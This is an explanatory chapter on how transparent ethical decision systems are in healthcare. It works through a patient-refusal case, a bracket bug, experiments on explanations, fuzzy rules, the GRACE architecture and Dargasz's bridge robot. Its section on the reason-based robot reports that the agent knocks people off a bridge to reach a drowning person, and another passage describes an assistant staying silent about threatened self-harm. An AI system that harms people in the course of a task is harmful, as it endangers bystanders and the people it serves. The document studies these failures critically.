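Suppose the patient with the mistaken fear recovers and then complains. He had told the nurse he did not want the antibiotic because he thought it would ruin his kidneys. She entered +2 for autonomy, which marks his refusal as fully autonomous. The system, which runs the five written rules, still recommended trying again, so she came back with a doctor and they talked him into it. He wants to know why they kept arguing when they had recorded his choice as fully autonomous.

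The hospital first asks an infectious disease specialist to check the scores. The nurse had found a warning about kidney damage in the patient's notes and concluded that he understood the risk. The specialist recognises that the warning is about a different antibiotic, which the doctor had considered and rejected the day before. The drug the patient refused poses little danger to his kidneys, so he misunderstood the risk and the right score is +1. A programmer or a philosopher reading the same notes would have thought the warning supported the patient's reason for refusing.

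With the corrected score, rule 4 recommends trying again. The system recommended that too, so the specialist might reasonably close the file.

A programmer who replays the case with the score the nurse actually entered finds a second error. At +2 the rules recommend accepting the refusal, but the system recommends trying again. The condition for rule 4 is N ∧ (H ∨ B), but whoever typed it in left out the brackets:

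```
not_autonomous and harm or large_loss
```

Most programming languages apply "and" before "or", so the computer evaluates (N ∧ H) ∨ B. It recommends trying again whenever a large benefit would be lost, even if the refusal is fully autonomous. This changes the advice for only five of the 125 combinations of scores, but one of them describes the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds. In the complaint, the missing brackets happened to cancel out the nurse's error. A clinician applying the rules by hand to the recorded scores would have noticed that their result differed from the computer's, but would probably have needed a programmer to find out why.

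An ethicist then reads the hospital's signed file of justifications. The justification given for rule 4 is that most patients who change their minds are glad of it afterwards. The infection specialist has often seen this happen, and the programmer confirms that the entry is attached to the right rule. The ethicist objects that a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous might be glad afterwards too, so this reason cannot explain why the rule treats the two kinds of patient differently. The annotation suggested for the decision tree, about choices based on a false belief, would explain the difference.

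The poor reason also made the programming error harder to find. Someone who tested the system on the religious patient and then looked at the file would have found advice to try again and a reason that seemed to support it.

The programmer needs to replay the case before the hospital corrects the scores. After the correction, the system's advice agrees with the rules, and the case no longer provides evidence of the missing brackets.

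### Why the specialists need each other

Few people have all three kinds of knowledge. Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose team included ethicists and computer scientists, warn that philosophers working alone can produce theories too abstract to implement, and that computer scientists working alone may implement a faulty version of a theory. They also want domain experts and social scientists to take part. Zhong and colleagues report that Poszler, Portmann and Lütge (2024) surveyed a similar mix of experts, from AI, the cognitive sciences and philosophy, for their views on machine ethics.

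Even specialists may not agree on which type of ethical theory a system uses. For the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each machine by theory type. After several rounds of discussion, they still could not agree on four papers. The team also sent its classifications to the systems' builders. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes, mostly minor ones. Some of the disagreement presumably arose because papers left out details, but a hospital buying a system may well receive no more detail than a published paper contains.

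### How many systems explain themselves

Most of the 48 machines in that survey would give a review panel little to examine. Nearly 35% provided an explanation of their output. Only 27% processed their input automatically, and for most of the others a person had to prepare it. Much of the encoding therefore happened before the program started, so its decision trace could not record it. About one in five had a user interface, and fewer than 17% let the user give feedback.

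Many of these machines were prototypes, and Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that the builders were concentrating on the ethics. Even so, 35% is a generous measure of transparency, because it includes every machine that offered an explanation, whether or not the explanation was faithful or anyone understood it.

Later work gives little reason to assume that builders have checked. Zhong and colleagues found that the field has no standard method of evaluation and that many publications include no evaluation, especially those on top-down designs. In one evaluation they describe, the researchers measured how accurately their system followed certain ethical principles but didn't specify which ones, so an ethicist could not assess the result.

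Krah and Tröschel (2026) have since published an updated survey of implementations in *Trends and challenges in machine ethics*. Language models will produce reasons for almost anything when asked, so including them in a count would probably raise the proportion of systems that explain their decisions, without showing that more of the explanations were true.

*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) treats a missing explanation as one of the grounds for contesting a machine's moral decision. In one of its examples, a military drone mistakes a selfie stick for a weapon, and the people it targets may receive little or no explanation. Even if they were told that "the object resembled a weapon", someone would still have to determine whether it did, why the software classified it as a weapon, and whether such a resemblance could ever justify an attack.

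### Can people follow readable models?

Dyoub and colleagues describe logic rules as "easily comprehensible by humans", and they want systems to be able to state the causes of their decisions to an average user. Experiments support this optimism for simple questions about small models, but less so for the questions a reviewer has to ask.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested people on decision trees with 3 to 11 end points that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. They chose animals because the subject needs only elementary biology, so the results mostly reflect how well people read trees. The 69 participants, 52 of whom completed every task, were data-mining experts, other IT specialists and students who had taken at least an introductory course in data mining.

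| Task | All participants | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% correct | 99% | About 97% |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | About the same as students | About the same as experts |
| Identify which facts must change, and which must stay the same, for the tree to give a different answer | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

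Classifying one animal is like the nurse's task of following one patient through the tree, and almost everyone could do it. Finding the unusual property is more like a certifier's work, because it means searching the tree for a small group that ends up somewhere unexpected. The experts led the students by about 2 percentage points on the first of these tasks and 25 on the second. These students already knew something about decision trees, so patients and their families might find the harder tasks even more difficult, but the experiment did not include anyone like them.

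When participants rated the difficulty of 11 decision trees, they found trees with more end points harder (a correlation of 0.97). But when they had to answer questions, the number of steps they followed down the tree affected their speed more consistently than its overall size did. A hospital could therefore help its nurses by putting the questions that settle the most common cases near the top, even if the tree stayed the same size.

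Participants also strongly preferred trees with meaningful names to trees with meaningless ones, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against misleading or ambiguous names. "Fully autonomous" is risky by this standard because it looks like ordinary English, so a nurse may apply it without learning that it requires an adequate understanding of the treatment.

The format can matter too. In an earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), summarised by Piltaver and colleagues, business students with no experience of such models used decision tables, trees and rules to classify cases, check statements and judge whether two models were equivalent. The results favoured tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. The medication rules would fit into such a table with four entries.

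### Reading too much into a clear explanation

People can understand an explanation and still draw conclusions from it that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. For about half of them the model was a decision tree, and for the others it was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

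- the structure of the model itself
- a chart of how the prediction changes with two of the inputs
- a counterfactual, which gives a change to the inputs that would change the prediction
- a ranking of the inputs by their overall importance

For each explanation, participants judged two statements, only one of which could be judged true or false from the explanation. The correct answer for the other was always "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, a ranking might show that body mass index is important, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

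People understood the charts and rankings best but also tended to read too much into them, and those who over-interpreted them were more confident than those who recognised what was missing. The evidence about misreading is weaker than the evidence about understanding, because in the study's main statistical analysis neither format led to significantly more misreading than showing people the model itself. People over-interpreted explanations of the decision tree somewhat more often than explanations of the logistic regression, which counts somewhat against the view that trees are safer for lay readers.

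A nurse could make the same mistake if a screen ranked autonomy as the most important input. She might infer that a higher autonomy score makes another conversation more likely, but under rule 4 a higher score can only make it less likely.

Clear explanations also don't necessarily teach people how a system behaves. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) compared explanations that stated the system's rule with explanations that cited past situations in which its advice had proved right or wrong. The rules helped people identify which factor had decided the advice, but neither kind of explanation enabled them to predict what the system would do next. Xuan and colleagues also cite work on public policy by Bell and colleagues, who found that black-box models could be as explainable as readable ones, possibly because the readable models gave people too much information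 at once.

These experiments concern facts about a model, so the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong. They could also test whether a nurse can predict a model's moral advice, but a perfect score would not show that she was right to follow the advice. Clancey found a similar gap in MYCIN's rules.

### "Why this and not that?"

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one outcome rather than another. It is the most promising way to reduce the need for specialists because it leaves out everything the two outcomes share. People often have an alternative in mind when they ask why something happened. The patient who complains wants to know why the staff tried again instead of accepting his refusal. If the software had been correct and the nurse had entered +1, the answer could have been: "We tried again because you had misunderstood what the drug does. If you had understood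 it and still refused, the advice would have been to accept your decision."

He needs no training to use this. He knows better than any specialist what he believed about the drug, and he can object if the staff have got it wrong. But the system should work out the contrast for him. The third task in the experiment with animals was essentially contrastive, and the students got 17% of those answers wrong even with the tree in front of them.

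Giving several contrasts may help. According to Xuan and colleagues, Bove and colleagues found that people understood more and were more satisfied when they saw several counterfactuals. The patient might also be told that the advice would have been to accept his refusal of the drug if it had put neither his health nor any large benefit at risk. He would then know that the danger mattered, which he could not learn from the first contrast. He still would not know whether the danger or the misunderstanding mattered more, and Xuan and colleagues point out that people may wrongly infer the importance of inputs from a counterfactual.

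A contrast can also accurately describe a faulty system. With the missing brackets and the recorded score of +2, the software would explain the advice like this: "The system recommended trying again because you would have lost a large benefit. If the benefit had been smaller, it would have recommended accepting your decision." An auditor who reran the case with a smaller benefit would find the explanation correct, and the patient and nurse might well find it reasonable. To recognise it as evidence of an error, a reader has to know that the size of the benefit should make no difference once a refusal is fully autonomous.

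Speith (2024) argues in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* that explanations can help identify where a machine's moral capacities are defective. The explanation with the missing brackets would reveal such a defect only to a reader who already knew what the rule was meant to be.

Some questions are about options the system did not consider. The patient's daughter may ask why the staff argued with him instead of asking her to talk to him. If the software compared only two options, its rules contain no reason for rejecting hers, and any reason given in an explanation generated from them would be made up. The same is true if she asks why nobody simply gave him the drug, so a person would have to answer both questions.

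### What plain language can lose

The Court of Justice has held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation for the person affected, so somebody has to translate the procedure into ordinary language. In *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, Speith (2023) proposes comprehensibility, assessability and fidelity as criteria for a good explanation. Translation usually improves comprehensibility, but small omissions can reduce fidelity considerably.

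Three versions of rule 4 show how much a few words can matter. Each begins "We try again if something such as a misunderstanding, pressure or depression may be affecting your decision". The comparison assumes that readers apply that phrase to exactly the same cases that "not fully autonomous" covers in the rule.

| How the sentence ends | Combinations in which its advice differs from rule 4 | A patient it gets wrong |
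|---|---|---|
| It ends there | 48 of 125 | The man with a passing virus who believes a false rumour about a medicine |
| "… and you could come to harm" | 12 of 125 | The depressed patient who refuses surgery for a facial growth |
| "… and you could come to harm or lose a large benefit" | None | None |

The first version is the easiest to remember, but a relative who relied on it would expect staff to press the man with the virus, even though the rule upholds his refusal. The second sounds complete and would probably satisfy most readers, but it misses 12 combinations, which a programmer could find in a few minutes by running both versions on every set of scores.

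Other losses do not show up in such a comparison. A translator, human or machine, might turn "your refusal was not fully autonomous" into "you were not able to decide for yourself", which is more familiar but false. The patient was mentally competent and had one wrong belief about a drug. If he had been unable to decide, other people might have had the authority to decide for him. A clinician or an ethicist should notice the difference at once, but a programmer would see the same recommendation in every case.

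The hospital's existing requirements for the patient's account do not test whether anyone understands it. Lage and colleagues, according to Xuan and colleagues, asked people to work out a model's output, to verify one and to predict how it would change with different inputs. Two of those tasks, together with the "cannot infer" question from Xuan and colleagues, would make a short test. As before, the numbers are illustrative:

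9. **Comprehension.** Twenty people without medical or technical training each read one patient's account. They answer three questions: whether the recommendation follows from the account, what the system would have recommended if one stated fact had been different, and one question that the account cannot settle, with "cannot tell" among the possible answers. *Unmet if* more than four people get any one of the questions wrong.

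### When a specialist has to be there

Not every explanation needs a specialist. A patient can correct a false statement about his beliefs, and a nurse can follow a trace of two or three steps. But neither can easily tell whether the explanation on the screen describes what the software did, or whether the rule behind it is defensible, so they have to rely on someone who has checked.

The hospital needs some specialists more often than others because the things they check change at different rates. An ethicist who has assessed the justification for a rule need not return to it until someone changes the rule or raises a new objection. A programmer has to check the procedure in each new version of the software, and replay individual cases when there is a dispute. If the system keeps learning from new cases, both may have to return much more often.

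Each patient's case needs a new encoding. Nobody can know in advance whether a patient has confused two antibiotics, so each time the hospital needs someone at the bedside who has medical knowledge and enough time to ask what the patient thinks the drug will do.

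## Choosing a technique, or combining several

Every technique still needs someone at the bedside, but the choice of technique determines how much of the rest of the decision process anyone can check, how easily the hospital can change it, and possibly how good the advice is. Researchers disagree about which of these should matter most.

### The mortgage applicant's complaint

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the software isn't given applicants' race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the software accepts the white applicants and rejects the black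 ones.

If the software is a complicated neural network, or a program produced by simulated evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it reaches a decision. Bostrom and Yudkowsky regard decision trees and Bayesian networks, which link facts by explicit probabilities, as much easier to inspect. If one of these were used to screen applicants, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of those who were born or once lived in poor areas.

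In this story, the approval rates and the ten test applicants are enough to establish that the software discriminates. The auditor has to look inside the software only to find the cause and remove it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want such systems to be predictable to the people they govern. They compare this with courts following precedent. Precedent ties future decisions to past ones, so people can know how a court will treat a contract before they sign it.

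A readable model is not necessarily predictable. If a hospital rebuilt its decision tree every month, staff could read each version but could not rely on last month's advice. A neural network with fixed weights and no randomness would give the same output for the same input for years, but it would be hard to predict what it would recommend for a new kind of patient.

### Systems that can change as norms change

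Chris Santos-Lang argues instead for neural networks and evolved programs, because the norms of any age must be free to change, including today's norms of transparency and predictability. Santos-Lang adds that people are harder for criminals to hack than machines are, partly because people don't fully satisfy those norms.

The concern about hacking has some merit. Anyone who has read the medication rules knows that entering +2 for autonomy produces the advice to accept, and a nurse at the end of a long shift might enter it for that reason. But staff could learn the same trick with an opaque system by trying different inputs, and an auditor would then find it harder to see what they were exploiting.

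The argument about changing norms seems weaker against written rules. If the hospital decides that doctors should correct false rumours even about trivial medicines, it can quickly rewrite rule 4, but a network trained on the old verdicts will keep reproducing them until someone retrains it. Kenward and Sinclair argue in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that encoding the current moral consensus risks reinforcing it and so inhibiting moral progress, but that trying to encode progressive norms risks this too. Choosing a different technique would not obviously remove either risk.

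Santos-Lang's more distinctive idea is to spread a mixture of approaches to ethics across a group of decision-makers. *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics* (2015) describes these as "ecosystem" approaches. Individual people also combine several approaches. Stress, for example, can force a nurse who usually acts from empathy to fall back on rules. A hospital could apply the group idea by running a learned model alongside its rules and reviewing every patient on whom they disagreed. The model's output would be used only to find cases for review, not as advice, although someone would need time to read the disagreements.

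### Whether readability costs accuracy

A hospital might reasonably accept a less readable model if it gave much better advice. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong on some inputs.

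Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. Many of COMPAS's predictions were wrong, so matching it is a modest achievement, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the opaque software for its accuracy.

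Images and open-ended language are different because each raw input means little on its own. A single pixel does not show whether a patient is frightened, and the word "kidneys" does not show whether he has confused two drugs. A rule written directly over thousands of pixels would be about as hard to understand as a network's weights. Learned models do well here largely because they can combine such inputs into useful quantities.

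The medication case contains both kinds of problem. Once the nurse has entered three scores, there are only 125 combinations, and the hospital can decide what it wants for each. If a network given the same scores differed from the rules, it would be departing from those decisions. It might do better if it could also read the conversation with the patient, but then much of its advantage would come from the encoding.

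### Principles attached to fuzzy rules

Designers can therefore keep the ethical rules readable and leave other parts of the system to sensors, people or learned models. *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) describes rules for almost the same dilemma as the medication case. A care robot brings a competent adult her medicine, and she refuses it. The robot can accept her decision, try again now or try again later.

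The system uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A severity of 7 out of 10, for instance, might count as half "medium" and half "high". The decision goes through these steps:

1. The robot supplies scores from 0 to 10 for the severity of the patient's condition and for her mental state.
2. Rules convert the scores into a level of risk. High severity with an average mental state means high risk, with a certainty of 0.9.
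3. Other rules convert the risk into an action. High risk means trying again now, also with a certainty of 0.9.
4. Every rule has tags for the moral principles behind it. For each principle, the system multiplies the strength with which each tagged rule applied by the rule's certainty, then adds up the results.

Suppose the robot rates the man with the mistaken fear as fully "high" in severity and fully "average" in mental state. The risk rule contributes 0.9. "High risk" is then true to a degree of 0.9, so the action rule contributes 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Both rules have tags for beneficence and nonmaleficence, so each of those principles scores 1.71, while autonomy scores 0.

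This is more informative than a list of rule numbers, but the totals can mislead. The zero means only that no rule that applied had an autonomy tag. Splitting one rule into two steps with the same tags could raise a principle's score without any moral change. Like the annotations on Bendel's trees, the tags have no effect on the action, so if someone mistakenly tagged the last rule "autonomy", the robot would act as before but report that autonomy had contributed.

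The trace begins with the two scores, so it does not show how the robot judged a mental state to be 5 rather than 8. The robot also has no input for what the patient believes. If the man with the mistaken fear and the man who refuses on religious grounds were both calm and lucid, they would receive the same scores and the same advice, to try again later.

As in the earlier version, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), human experts write the rules by hand. Dyoub and Lisi checked them for gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicates, and found none. They then compared the rules with the expectations of three stakeholders, who all wanted an additional input, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The revised system includes it, with a rule that serious consequences call for trying again now. This would make the advice worse for the religious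 patient, who will probably die, because "try again now" would reach a strength of 0.94 and "try again later" only 0.49.

The stakeholders also disagree about how much risk justifies pressing a patient. All three would accept a refusal when the risk is below 50%.

| Stakeholder | Try again later | Try again now |
|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | 50% to 80% | Above 80% |
| Clinician | 50% to just under 60% | 60% or more |
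| Hospital ethics board | 50% to 70% | Above 70% |

In one example, the risk is 63.1% and the system advises trying again now, which only the clinician wants. The system counts as valid if, for every input, at least one stakeholder agrees closely enough with its output. This makes disagreement visible, but a system could count as valid even if it agrees only with the clinician about one patient and only with the advocate about the next.

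Outsiders can find mistakes in arithmetic they can read. In one test, the patient advocate expects "accept" to reach a strength above 0.70. Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.64 and propose raising one rule's certainty, which increases the strength to 0.72. But they leave out the final rule's certainty of 0.88, which their own formula includes. Including it lowers the two strengths to about 0.56 and 0.63, so the system still fails the test with the proposed change.

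### One decision through GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) puts readable ethical reasoning around an agent of almost any design. A Moral Module determines which types of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, proposes a particular action, and a Guard checks it before it happens. A Moral Advisor, such as a committee of experts, can correct the system afterwards.

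Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant that uses a language model. A patient writes that he is going to the park, will hurt himself and does not want anyone to intervene.

| Step | What happens | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The Moral Module identifies a private location, an explicit wish and a foreseeable harm | The facts, but not necessarily how the software drew them from the message |
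| Rules | Three rules apply: protect private data, follow the patient's wishes, report foreseeable harm | Everything |
| Conflicts | Reporting harm outranks privacy, but nothing ranks it against the patient's wishes | Everything |
| Choice | The Decision-Making Module chooses to report the danger and proposes a phone call | The choice, but not what produced it |
| Check | The Guard confirms that the number belongs to an emergency service | The check, if its builders use explicit rules |

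The rules permit two incompatible actions, reporting the danger and staying silent. Every step up to that point is readable, but the language model then makes the choice that matters most to the patient. It might estimate how likely he is to harm himself, or consider its own therapeutic goals. In the example it reports the danger, but the rules would also have allowed it to do nothing. When a conflict like this is unresolved, a hospital should call a person before the system acts.

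The rule about reporting harm came from the Moral Advisor. An earlier version of the assistant did nothing when the patient announced his plan, because calling for help would have revealed his location. The Moral Advisor objected, so the system added the rule and ranked it above every rule that had applied in that case.

This way of learning could go wrong in the medication case. Suppose the system has one rule, to accept refusals, and so accepts the refusal of the man with the mistaken fear. The adviser objects that harm would follow. The system adds "if harm would follow, try again", ranks it above the first rule and then presses the religious patient too. If the adviser now cites the religious patient's refusal as the reason to accept it, each rule outranks the other. To avoid this, the adviser has to cite the fact that this refusal is fully autonomous, unlike the first man's, and the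 system has to be able to recognise the difference.

### A robot that learned to rank its duties

Lisa Dargasz, who also worked on GRACE, built and tested a simpler agent on the same principle in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). The agent is a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It can knock people off the bridge by colliding with them, and people sometimes fall into the river from the shore. A software "moral judge" taught it not to push anyone in and to rescue anyone in the water, with rescue ranked higher.

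In one test, the robot stands directly above someone on the bridge while another person is drowning:

1. The simulation supplies two labels, "person on the bridge" and "person in the water".
2. Both duties apply. The software compares the moves that each allows and finds none in common, because the quickest way to the drowning person is down and the other duty forbids that move.
3. Rescue ranks higher, so the duty not to push drops out.
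4. A neural network trained for rescues selects "down", and the robot knocks the person off the bridge.

Steps 2 and 3 are readable. The labels are supplied ready-made, whereas a real robot would need sensors and probably a learned model to produce them. The network then chooses the moves. The trace would contain the word "rescue", but the judge and the network applied it differently. The judge expected the robot to save whoever had fallen in first, while the network had learned to go to the nearest person, even if the robot had just pushed that person in.

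If the robot had not yet learned a ranking, the software would have chosen between the duties at random.

Dargasz also trained an agent without a readable layer, using a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing people. Over 1,000 test runs each, the results were:

| Result | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
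| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents completed every rescue that came up, but the reward-trained agent had more people to rescue because it had learned where someone would fall and waited there. The difference in pushing is more important. The reward-trained agent let the person on the bridge move on and still reached the drowning person in time, whereas the reason-based agent dropped the lower-ranked duty as soon as the two duties conflicted.

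The more transparent technique gave a worse result here, but probably not because it was transparent. The labels did not include how long the drowning person had left. A rule to wait when there was enough time would be just as readable, provided the robot could estimate that time.

Because people can read the ranking, they can also reconsider it. Dargasz made drowning and pushing probabilistic and started 1,000 runs from this dilemma. The robot pushed people off the bridge 456 times and made 761 rescues. When the chance of drowning at each step rose from 10% to 30%, it still pushed people 450 times but made only 413 rescues. An ethics committee might want a different ranking at those odds, and could see which ranking to change.

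### Rules over a language model

Dyoub and Lisi suggest that their rules could check a language model's proposed responses and block or flag any that exceed a risk threshold. GRACE could also contain a language model. Brophy's account of these models suggests that if nobody can locate a coherent reason among their billions of parameters, adding rules will not reveal one and can only limit what the model does.

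That limit may be enough when the rules leave one option. If rule 4 permits only "try again", the recommendation is the same however the model arrived at its proposal. If the rules permit several options, the model selects one, so the hospital should log how many options the rules left in each case. A high average would mean that the recommendations depended mostly on the model.

A greater problem is that the language model may also supply the facts, and could wrongly label the patient's refusal as fully autonomous. Still, facts are easier to check than reasons. The model can show the patient's words beside each fact, and the nurse, who heard him, can correct any mistakes.

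Rules also miss facts that nobody thought to list. The patient might mention that his sister stopped breathing after taking the same drug. None of the five medication rules covers this, but a language model's output would probably reflect that his fear might be justified. Even without the power to change the advice, the model could help by passing the case to a doctor.

Adding rules to a finished model can also make it fail at its task. In another of Dargasz's simulations, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. An agent trained without the ban on pushing kept trying to use that bridge after the ban was added, and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. An agent trained with the ban in force took the other bridge and delivered every time. A hospital that buys a language model and adds rules afterwards is closer to the first case, so it needs to test the model and the rules together as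 well as separately. Adding rules can also improve a model. Jahn and colleagues cite work in which adding symbolic moral reasoning to Delphi made it more consistent and harder to mislead.

### A procedure for choosing

A hospital can work through these questions in order. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

1. **What could wrong advice do?** The hospital writes down the worst wrong recommendation and whether anyone could reverse it in time. Published minimum levels of interpretability are a useful starting point, but a small system can still kill someone. If the harm could be severe and irreversible, the default should be a fully visible procedure.
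2. **Can people list the relevant facts?** Three clinicians go through 30 past refusals and write down every fact that would change their advice. If the last ten cases add nothing new, written rules or a small tree will probably work. If new facts keep appearing, any fixed list of inputs will leave some patients out.
3. **Does a less readable method give better advice?** The hospital builds the readable version first and compares the two on new cases. Clinicians judge the cases where they differ without knowing which system gave which advice. If the learned model wins because it uses a fact that the rules lack, the developers add that fact to the rules and repeat the comparison.
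4. **Who has to inspect the decision?** Nurses, patients, certifiers and investigators each try to use the records they would actually receive, in the time they would actually have. If the certifier cannot finish reading the rules, calling them fully visible is not much help.
5. **Where does visibility stop?** At every such point, the hospital names someone who can check the output against independent evidence, such as the patient's own words. If nobody can do this, the hospital should not use that part for a decision with severe consequences.
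6. **When must a person decide?** The hospital fixes the conditions in advance. They should include a missing or disputed input, an unresolved conflict between rules, a relevant fact outside the list and a serious disagreement among ethicists.

For the medication case, the answers favor written rules or a small decision tree, probably with an added input for how often staff have already tried to persuade the patient. The nurse might use a language model to suggest questions or point out an unexpected remark, but she or a doctor should confirm every score. The patient whose sister stopped breathing should go straight to a doctor.

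Handing a case to a person helps only if that person feels free to disagree with the machine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that an official who would take the blame for a bad override may prefer to follow the system and blame it for the outcome. A nurse who has to justify every override, but not every decision to follow the advice, is under the same pressure. The hospital could ask her to record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation, and to give a reason whenever she changes that judgement.
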